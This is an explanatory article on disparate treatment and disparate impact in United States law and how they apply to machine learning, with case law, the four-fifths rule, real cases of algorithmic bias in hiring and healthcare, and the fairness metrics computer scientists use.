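# Disparate Treatment and Disparate Impact in Machine Learning: Deliberate and Unintended Discrimination

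## What do disparate treatment and disparate impact mean?

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are the two main forms of discrimination in United States civil rights law. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait. Protected traits are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts different treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An example is a height requirement that excludes most women from a job that short people can do well. American lawyers usually call disparate treatment "intentional discrimination", while a disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate.

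Courts and legislators developed both ideas for decisions that people made with the help of paper tests and diplomas. Organisations now hand many such decisions to machine learning models. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These examples are its training data. Each one consists of features (the inputs, such as an applicant's years of experience) and usually a label (the answer the model should learn, such as whether an earlier employer promoted that person). In automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, the features come from a sound recording and the label is its transcript.

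The legal ideas are awkward to apply to this software. An ASR model may make more mistakes for speakers of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, even though no engineer chose that result and the code never mentions race. This is a disparity, a measured difference between groups that may or may not be justified, lawful or wrong. A model can also pick up a protected trait through a proxy, a feature such as a postcode or a first name that carries information about a protected trait without being one itself.

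The United States has no single discrimination statute. Congress mostly passed separate laws for each sector, including employment in 1964, housing in 1968 and credit in 1974. These laws apply just as much when the decision-maker uses machine learning, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. Courts developed most of the doctrine under the employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It applies to employers with at least fifteen employees and prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

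### Proving disparate treatment

The official summary of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 U.S. Supreme Court case about firefighters' promotion exams, describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination and disparate impact as the result of policies "not intended to discriminate but in fact have a disproportionately adverse effect" on minorities. The key words for disparate treatment are "because of". Under the current text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, an employer may not dismiss, refuse to hire or otherwise disadvantage an individual because of one of the five traits.

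Sometimes a worker has direct evidence of disparate treatment, such as a written rule or an email in which a manager explains that customers prefer men. Usually there is no such evidence, and courts let the worker prove discrimination by inference. The usual method comes from McDonnell Douglas v. Green (1973), which opens the chapter on individual claims in the Federal Judicial Center's (2012) guide for judges. A rejected applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied and was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. This rules out the two most common innocent explanations, that she couldn't do the job or that there was no job. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. If it does, she can still win by showing that the reason is a pretext, for instance because the employer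 blamed a gap in her CV but hired a man with the same gap.

Since 1991, she has only had to show that her trait was "a motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if other factors also played a part. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages, but is still found to have broken the law. An employer cannot justify intentional discrimination as a business necessity. There is a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require someone of a particular religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not include race in it.

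### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact as a ground of liability in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The Court's argument depends on the history of the Dan River power station in Draper, North Carolina, which the opinion describes at length (reprinted in FindLaw, 2024).

Until 1965 Duke Power openly sorted workers by race. Black employees, who made up 14 of the plant's 95 workers when the suit began, could work only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any of the other four departments. This was a clear case of disparate treatment, which Title VII made illegal from 2 July 1965.

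The company dropped the racial rule that year. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma from new hires in every department except Labor, and it now required one for transfers out of Labor as well. On 2 July, the day the statute took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking work outside Labor. In September it began to let existing workers without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett, which tests mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

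In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court cited figures from a different EEOC case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's own workforce, so we can't tell from them how large the disparity at Dan River was. The direction of the disparity was clear, though, because the appeals court had already agreed that white workers did far better on the requirements.

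The appeals court had also found no intention to discriminate, and had upheld the requirements for that reason. The Supreme Court left that finding in place, and Duke Power had even paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. All the participating justices still ruled against the company. The date when Duke Power introduced the aptitude tests may raise suspicion about its motives, but the decision does not rely on that suspicion.

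Chief Justice Warren Burger had several reasons for looking at effects. Black North Carolinians had attended inferior segregated schools, so a seemingly neutral schooling requirement continued the earlier exclusion. The requirements also served no apparent purpose. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the diploma rule still performed satisfactorily, and white non-graduates were promoted at almost the same rate as white employees overall. The company had adopted both requirements "without meaningful study" of their relation to job performance; a vice president testified that management thought they would raise the general quality of the workforce. Burger also drew on the statute's clause about ability tests, which protects a test only if the employer has not "designed, intended or used" it to discriminate. The EEOC had read that clause as permitting only job-related tests,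 and the Court deferred to that reading. Burger concluded, in the opinion's best-known line, that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to the ability to do the job.

Burger allowed employers to keep their tests, provided the tests measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". He did not tell employers to prefer less qualified people.

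The case for disparate impact is weakest on the original statutory text. In 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, argued that the words "because of" make the original prohibition one about motive, and that the Court in Griggs derived liability for effects from Congress's "supposed purpose". This argument has some merit. A defender of Griggs can reply that Congress also barred employers from classifying workers in ways that would "tend to deprive" them of opportunities, which sounds like a concern with results, but "because of" governs that clause too. Whichever reading was better when Griggs was decided in 1971, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

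### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Congress did so in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, largely in reaction to another Supreme Court case. Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery with a mostly non-white workforce on the cannery line and a mostly white one in its other jobs. The Court held that raw workforce statistics could not make out a claim, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice behind the disparity. It also held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, after which the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress put the burden of persuasion back on the employer and kept the demand for a particular practice. A claim that gets as far as trial now runs like this:

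1. The worker demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of a protected trait.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity.

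Suppose a call centre interviews applicants by telephone, transcribes the recordings with ASR software, and has a model score the transcripts. AAE speakers pass less often than other applicants. A rejected applicant would first have to show that the scoring caused the disparity, rather than, say, the centre's choice of where to advertise. The centre would then have to show that the score helps predict who does well on the telephones, which is hard if the score mostly reflects transcription errors. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the same point about machine-scored résumés, writing that the old question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Even with good evidence of this, the centre could lose if the applicant found a recogniser that worked as well overall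 with a smaller gap between groups, and the centre refused to switch.

Two details of the 1991 text matter for software. Workers must normally show the effect of each practice separately, but they may challenge a decision process as a whole if they can show that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". An opaque model seems to fit that exception. Congress also never defined "job related" or "business necessity". A court that requires proof that a score predicts performance will reach very different results from one that accepts any rational business purpose, which is all the Office of Legal Counsel would require.

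### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference between groups' selection rates is large enough to count. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in the section that appears as the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010). Each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact.

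Say an employer chooses 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well below 0.8. The employer would have needed to choose 40 people from the smaller group to reach the line. (The census and test figures in Griggs, put through the same arithmetic, give about 0.35 for diplomas and 0.10 for the tests.)

This is a screening guide that helps an agency decide where to look, but it does not settle liability. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may have an excellent justification, and the agencies allow exceptions in both directions. They may disregard differences that rest on small numbers. If an employer takes 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, but changing two decisions would have closed the gap. The guidelines also let a smaller difference count if it is significant "in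 both statistical and practical terms". If a model screens 10,000 people from each group and passes 50% of one and 45% of the other, the ratio is 0.9, which is above the line. But 500 fewer people from the second group pass, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

The ratio can also hide a large difference in failure rates, because it compares success rates. If 2% of one group and 8% of another fail a test, the pass rates are 98% and 92%, and their ratio is 0.94. The test isn't flagged, even though people in the second group fail four times as often.

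As a matter of enforcement policy, the agencies also look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process, and usually leave the components alone if the total shows no adverse impact. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), however, the Supreme Court refused to let an employer use a balanced total as a defence for a test that had screened out Black candidates at an early stage. The Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines themselves unlawful in June 2026, though a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that the opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations.

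### The constitutional rule is narrower

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments but not private firms, works differently from Title VII, which is a statute. The case that established this resembles Griggs. Applicants to the Washington, D.C. police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on "Test 21", a federal examination of vocabulary, reading and comprehension. Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants. Title VII did not yet cover the federal government when the case began, so the rejected applicants relied on the Constitution, and the appeals court applied the Griggs standard in their favor.

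The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Davis* (1976) reversed that. An official act is not unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact"; the challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. The facts also weighed against the applicants, since 44% of recent recruits were Black and the department had made a special effort to recruit them. Impact can still be evidence, however. The Court added that one may often infer a discriminatory purpose from all the relevant facts, including the fact that a law "bears more heavily on one race than another". Weinzweig (1983) notes in *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* that the challenger does not have to prove purpose separately when a government uses an explicit racial category.

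Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts considered every qualified veteran for civil service jobs ahead of every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a state employee of twelve years, repeatedly passed the examinations but was ranked below male veterans with lower scores. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case, so any legislator could see that women would lose out.

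The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the preference by seven votes to two. It conceded that it would be "disingenuous" to call the harm to women unintended, if that meant that legislators had acted involuntarily or could not have foreseen it. But it held that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The decision-maker must have chosen the course of action at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on the group. The legislature wanted to reward veterans and accepted the harm to women. One can see this distinction and still find the standard very forgiving, since a legislature that cared more about women might have settled for a smaller preference.

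### Direct and indirect discrimination

European and British lawyers use the similar terms direct and indirect discrimination. Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral provision, criterion or practice that puts people who share the trait at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. These are the nearest counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact, but not exact equivalents. Direct discrimination does not require a motive, so a well-meaning official who uses the wrong criterion can commit it. The proportionality test also requires judges to weigh the aim against the harm, whereas Title VII's test concerns the needs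 of the job.

### Five things that "intent" can mean

Feeney lost her case because the court distinguished between two senses of "intended", but the word has more than two. Suppose a company's telephone line uses an ASR model that misunderstands Black callers more often than white ones. Someone who says the company "intended" this might mean any of the following.

- Hostility: the people in charge dislike Black callers and enjoy the result.
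- Purpose: they bear nobody any ill will, but they want fewer Black callers, perhaps because they think those callers spend less, and they chose the model for that reason.
- Knowing use of a trait: they feed each caller's race into the system as a feature, possibly with the idea of improving the service.
- Foresight of an effect: they tested the model, saw the gap, and launched it because it was cheap.
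- Failure to check: they never measured errors by group at all.

In ordinary speech people blur these distinctions, and arguments about "biased algorithms" often go wrong because one person denies hostility while another is alleging a failure to check. The law is more precise. Disparate treatment does not require hostility. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), an employer made women pay more than men towards the same monthly pension because women on average live longer. The statistics were accurate and the employer was not hostile to women, but the Supreme Court still found a violation of Title VII because the employer had knowingly used sex to set contributions. A rule that is neutral on paper also counts as disparate treatment if its purpose is to exclude. Under the Constitution, foreseeing that a rule will disadvantage a group is not enough, as the Court held in Feeney, although it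 can support an inference of purpose.

A failure to check is the furthest of the five from what most people call intent. It fairly describes Duke Power's conduct as the courts saw it, since the company adopted its requirements without finding out what they measured. Disparate impact law can cover such conduct without stretching the meaning of "intent". Much of the trouble with machine learning involves either a failure to check or a harder variant of knowing use, in which the model infers the trait from proxies and no person knows it.

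None of these states of mind determines how much harm follows. If a manager adds a test to keep older applicants out, those applicants may still pass it as often as everybody else, and then there may be nobody with a loss to sue over. In the table below, "intent" means purpose.

| | Little or no disparity | Large disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Someone means to disadvantage the group | The manager's test, which older applicants pass anyway | Duke Power's rule, before July 1965, that Black employees could work only in Labor |
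| Nobody means to | A typing test for a typing job, with similar pass rates at all ages | Duke Power's diploma rule, on the courts' finding about its motives; an ASR model that fails mainly on AAE speakers |

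## How does bias arise when nobody intends it?

Before training a machine learning model, somebody has to decide what it should predict, which examples it should learn from and which facts about each example to include. Training then searches a very large number of possible rules for the one that best meets an objective, usually minimizing the average error on the examples. When one group ends up with worse results, the cause is often one of those earlier decisions, and whoever made it may have been thinking about something else, such as which data the company already had.

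Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, traced unintended discrimination to five causes: the choice of what to predict, labels that record past prejudice, unrepresentative samples, features that are too coarse, and proxies. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, credited the article with helping to prompt a large field of research on algorithmic fairness. Barocas and Selbst (2015) had already explained the same causes to the EEOC in plainer words in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, the source of most of the hiring examples below.

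### Choosing what to predict

An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants first has to turn "good" into something measurable, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or years in the job. Reasonable people will disagree about which is best, and the choice can greatly affect a protected group. If the employer picks years in the job, the model will give lower scores to people who resemble those who left to look after children.

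The best-documented case comes from medicine. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, outputs and objective, which is unusual for outside researchers. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

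The software did not use race. Even so, at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The gap arose like this:

1. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. Health has no single measure, so they used a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. Insurance claims record costs precisely.
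3. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, the difference was $1,801 a year. Every patient in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own behaviour.
4. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

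The model was good at predicting cost, the task its developers had set. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Even a developer who compared predictions with outcomes separately for each race would have found almost nothing wrong, because the outcome in the data was cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The figure was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it flagged accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

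The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, with the Black share of patients receiving extra help rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in advance, so the experiment with new labels is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

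It is hard to find anyone here who intended the bias. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products, it too measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Doctors reviewed many of the cases and made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing patients at random within each band of scores.

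Checking a label for bias doesn't always require much data. A later study of the same problem, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

### Labels that record past prejudice

An employer can choose a sensible target and still have bad labels for it. Suppose the target is job performance, the labels are supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors gave disabled workers lower ratings for the same work. The training procedure treats those ratings as correct because it has nothing to check them against. It finds features that go with low ratings, including some that disabled workers share, and the model gives low scores to new applicants who have them. In another of Barocas and Selbst's examples, an employer has consistently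 rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, and a model trained on those decisions does the same.

The usual test of a model doesn't catch this. Developers hold back some of the old records and count how often the model's answers match the recorded ones. But the same supervisors wrote those records, so a model that reproduces their prejudice will do well on the test, and a fairer one may do worse.

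Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a famous example of unintended bias. According to *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021), the tool gave job candidates between one and five stars, and Amazon had trained it on employees' résumés from a ten-year period, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or the names of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected this but could not be sure that the tool wouldn't disadvantage women in some other way, and dropped the project.

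People usually attribute the bias in the Amazon case to prejudiced labels, and they may be right. Going by Páez's account, it could also have come from the sample, if Amazon judged its female applicants fairly but had so few of them that the word "women's" hardly ever appeared on a successful résumé.

### Samples that leave people out

A group may be scarce in an employer's records because the employer refused to hire its members, recruited in places where few of them live, or relied on a website that they found harder to use. Members of the group may also be missing from data unrelated to employment. In 2009 Hewlett-Packard looked into a claim that its webcams could not detect Black people. Kusner and Loftus cite that case and think that developers of face detection software with this fault probably trained it largely on white faces, which is a plausible inference from how the software fails.

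Scarce data does harm partly because a pattern is hard to find in a few examples. It also does harm through averaging, even when the patterns are clear.

Barocas and Selbst imagine a job in which many younger employees and a few older ones excel, but the two groups have different credentials. Suppose that training comes down to choosing between two rules for judging applicants. Rule 1 relies on the credentials common among good younger employees, and is wrong about 5% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones. Rule 2 relies on signs of ability that work fairly well for everyone, and is wrong about 10% of each group.

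| | Errors on group A | Errors on group B | Average error, 90% of data from A | Average error, 50% of data from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Rule 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With 90% of the data from group A, rule 1 has an average error of (0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 7.5%. This is lower than rule 2's 10%, so training picks rule 1. With equal shares, rule 1's average error rises to 17.5%, and training picks rule 2. The two rules tie when group A supplies 80% of the data.

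Nobody intended the gap between 5% and 30%, but it resulted from people's choice of data and their decision to minimise the average error rate. If the developers had told the computer to minimise the error rate of whichever group fares worse, it would have picked rule 2 for any mix of the two groups.

Whether rule 1 is a mistake depends on who actually applies. If half of the real applicants are older, it is a mistake even for an employer who cares only about accuracy, because the lopsided sample led to a rule that gets 17.5% of applicants wrong when 10% was possible. If 90% of the real applicants are younger, the sample was representative. Among 10,000 applicants, rule 1 then makes 750 mistakes and rule 2 makes 1,000. Switching to rule 2 would mean 200 fewer errors for older people and 450 more for younger people. Collecting more representative data won't settle whether to switch, since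 the data already match the applicants.

The example is artificial in allowing only two rules. In practice, there is often a third rule that uses each set of credentials where it is informative and does well on both groups. To find it, the training procedure needs enough examples from group B and a model flexible enough to represent this more complicated rule. Determining how far this explains the error gaps in speech recognition would require studying the recordings and dialects.

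### Features that are too coarse

Adding more people to a dataset doesn't help if the dataset omits the facts that would distinguish them. Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity and give the reputation of an applicant's university as an example.

Suppose 100 capable people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 40 from the first group but only 10 from the second went to a famous university. The employer has little information about skill, so its hiring model recommends people with the famous degree. It overlooks 60 capable people from the first group and 90 from the second. This can happen even if every record is correct, the groups are the same size, and past prejudice didn't affect the labels, because the data doesn't distinguish capable graduates of obscure colleges from incapable ones.

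The remedy is to measure skill more directly, for example with a sample of the work itself. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that some companies had done something similar with public data, finding skilled people whom employers used to miss and making their customers' workforces more diverse. But looking up a degree costs the employer nothing, while better information costs money, so an employer may rationally decide that finding the other 90 people isn't worth it. That decision mostly harms the group those people belong to, even though it isn't based on group membership.

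### Proxies

Even a model with good labels, a representative sample and detailed features can produce a large disparity between groups if the features that best predict performance are also proxies for membership in a protected group.

Evolv, a company that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would soon quit, found that one of the best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. That makes sense, because a long commute wears people down. But American cities are racially segregated. If a workplace is in a mostly white suburb, Black applicants will on average live further away, and a model that penalises distance will reject them more often. Evolv knew this and removed the feature, but according to Barocas and Selbst, other companies used it. Lenders face the same problem with postcodes. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant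 in the Age of AI* warns that a lending algorithm that gives weight to postcodes could systematically disadvantage applicants of colour.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* explains why it is difficult to list and delete every proxy for race. Programmers usually leave race itself out of the inputs, but income, postcode and arrest record all correlate with it to some degree, and there is no agreed definition of a racial proxy. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how useful a feature must be before an employer may use it anyway. Evolv's decision to drop the feature was a judgment call, and a company that kept it could truthfully say that the feature predicts who will leave.

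Proxies are also awkward for disparate impact law. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A court can in principle deal with the first kind by asking the employer to show that the model predicts job performance. A model that relies on an accurate proxy may pass that test, because the unequal distribution it has picked up is real. (Whether relying on a proxy can also count as intentional discrimination is a separate legal question.)

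### A rule that somebody wrote

Deliberate discrimination in software can be much simpler than this. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In May 2022 the EEOC sued it under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. A programmer could write such a rule in a line or two. According to the EEOC's press release, the company rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

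One applicant caught the age bias by applying twice. The software rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later, she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reported.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the statute would not protect. In 2023 it settled for $365,000. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), which is expressly not an admission of wrongdoing, the company may not screen tutors by age or ask for a date of birth before making an offer, although it may ask whether they are over 18. It had by then stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

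The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint in this case alleged only that the software asked applicants for their dates of birth and rejected those above the age cut-offs. On that account, the software applied a fixed rule, as a clerk with written instructions would have, and did not learn a pattern from training data. Many news reports, however, called it a case about artificial intelligence.

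### Masking

An employer who wanted to exclude older people, but avoid the legal risk of writing an age cut-off into the code, could choose a model's inputs and training data so that the model excludes them. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. One way is to use a proxy that seems innocent. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* (Barocas, 2014) discusses a blogger's example in which a lender guesses people's race from the music they like and denies them loans. Another way is to pick biased data. A manager who knows that one branch of the company always gave older workers poor ratings might ask for the model to be trained on that branch's records.

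Barocas and Selbst thought in 2015 that deliberate discrimination hidden in a model deserved less attention than unintended discrimination. They argued that prejudiced employers already often go unpunished because discrimination is hard to prove, so such employers have little to gain from hiding it in a complex and costly model. Páez is more worried, since vendors of hiring software seldom disclose how they built it, and could hide discrimination behind lawful-looking features even if they did. Training a model has become much cheaper since 2015, which weakens the argument about cost. But employers still seem to have little need to hide discrimination this way, because a biased manager can reject someone after an interview without building a model.

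Masking and accident can produce the same software. Two companies could train a model on the same branch's records, with the same code and settings. An engineer at the first might choose those records because they were the tidiest, while a manager at the second might choose them to keep older people out. The two models would be identical and give every applicant the same score, so nobody could tell from testing them which company meant to discriminate.

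### Code, data and design

In a 2026 paper, Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois sorts cases of algorithmic discrimination by whether they arise from code, data, or design; the abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). The source is code when someone deliberately wrote the discriminatory rule, data when the system learned a pattern from skewed examples, and design when someone chose the features or the target without testing the effect. Eboigbe links code to disparate treatment, data to disparate impact, and untested design to a duty to investigate, which courts have barely developed.

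The alleged iTutorGroup rule is a clear example of bias in code, prejudiced performance ratings are an example of bias in data, and using cost as a label for medical need is an example of bias in design. The division also explains why a defence that works against one claim can hurt against another. A company accused of disparate treatment can reasonably answer that its model just learned from its past decisions, but in saying so it comes close to admitting that the model caused a disparate impact.

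The scheme works less well as a guide to anyone's state of mind. The gap in the averaging example arises only when a lopsided dataset is combined with an objective that rewards the lowest average error, so it belongs under both data and design. Masking is a bigger problem, because a manager who picks biased records on purpose has discriminated through data, but the claim against the company would be for disparate treatment.

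To find out what people intended, an investigator needs records of how they built the system.

| What happened | Code | Design documents and messages | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote an exclusion rule | The cut-off itself | Perhaps an instruction to add it | Hardly needed |
| Someone masked the discrimination | Ordinary training code | Perhaps a reason for choosing the data or features that refers to the group | Perhaps comparisons by group, after which the team kept the more unequal version |
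| The team foresaw the gap and accepted it | Ordinary training code | A discussion of the gap and of the cost of fixing it | A measured gap, dated before the launch |
| The team never checked | Ordinary training code | No mention of the group | Overall accuracy only |

Reading the code settles the matter only in the first row. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) observes that the direct use of a protected trait is not hard to recognise, since one can read the code or run an experiment. The rejected tutor's experiment showed that the date of birth made the difference, but it could not have shown whether a programmer had typed in the cut-off or a model had learned it from years of rejections. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that reading the code is not enough for a trained model, so investigators must examine the training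 data and probe the outputs. That can locate the cause of a disparity, but any evidence of motive will usually be in the documents.

Often there are no useful documents showing how a bias arose. mathbabe's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), a practitioner's response to Barocas and Selbst, says that modellers often never measure how their work affects the people it is used on, so nobody notices the bias. Such a company has no test results to hand over, while a more careful competitor that measured the gap between groups has created evidence against itself. Even in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the parties planned to deal first with whether tutors were employees and only later with the applicants whom the software had rejected. They settled before the second stage, so the court never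 had to decide who wrote the rule or why.

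## How is each kind of discrimination measured in a model?

An investigator who cannot get a company's documents can often still run its model and count the results. Computer scientists have therefore tried to define discrimination in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, and they named two of their definitions after the legal ones. In these definitions, x stands for a person's ordinary features, z for the protected trait (0 for one group and 1 for the other), ŷ for the model's decision and y for the correct answer. In hiring, ŷ = 1 means that the model selects the applicant. P means probability and the vertical bar means "among", so P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) is the share of group 0 that the model selects.

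### Treatment, impact and mistreatment

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, put three definitions side by side:

- A model avoids disparate treatment if P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x). Someone who already knows a person's other features learns nothing more about the decision from the trait.
- It avoids disparate impact if P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1). It selects the same share of each group.
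- It avoids disparate mistreatment if P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1). It is wrong equally often about each group.

"Disparate mistreatment" was their new term for an error-rate gap, a difference between groups in how often a model is wrong.

A model usually breaks the treatment condition by taking the trait as an input, so that changing the trait alone changes the output. The rejected tutor who applied to iTutorGroup again with a new date of birth was testing for this. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab applies the same idea to software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. According to the post, the software shows disparate treatment if it misses a Black pedestrian but detects a white one in the same place, in the same clothes and at the same time of day. It shows disparate impact if it performs equally well for both in any given situation but badly in mostly Black neighbourhoods,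 unless the developers have a business reason for this.

For impact, most people use a ratio instead of Zafar's strict equality. It comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, who borrowed the threshold of the four-fifths rule. In their terms, a set of decisions has disparate impact if

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) / P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where group 1 is the majority.

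Mistreatment has several versions, because a model can be wrong in different ways. The false positive rate is the share of people who get a "yes" among those whose correct answer is "no", and the false negative rate is the share who get a "no" among those whose correct answer is "yes". Zafar and colleagues suggest that a court using a risk score to decide whom to jail before trial might care most about equal false positive rates, since jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. A lender might care more about false negatives, where someone who would have repaid is denied a loan.

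A model can pass two of these tests and fail the third. In a hypothetical example from Zafar and colleagues, police software decides which of three men and three women to stop and search for weapons. It has no disparate impact because it stops two men and two women, and no disparate mistreatment because its error rates are the same for both sexes. It does show disparate treatment, because it stops a woman with a suspicious bulge in her clothing but not a man with the same bulge at the same distance from a crime scene.

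### Equal selection, unequal errors

Suppose that a hiring model chooses among 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Selected and qualified | 45 | 30 |
| Selected but unqualified | 5 | 20 |
| Qualified but rejected | 5 | 20 |

The model selects half of each group, so the selection ratio is 1.0 and it passes the impact test. But it fails the mistreatment test badly, because it wrongly rejects 5 of the 50 qualified people in group A (10%) and 20 of the 50 in group B (40%). In group B, the model finds 30 qualified people, which is only slightly better than the 25 or so that choosing 50 people at random would find.

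A model can also have equal error rates but unequal selection rates. If groups A and B are the same size, with 50 qualified people in A and 20 in B, a model that makes no mistakes will select 50 and 20. Its error rates are zero for both groups, but its selection ratio is 0.4. Zafar and colleagues think the impact measure is misleading in such a case, because an employer could equalise the selection rates only by rejecting qualified people or accepting unqualified ones.

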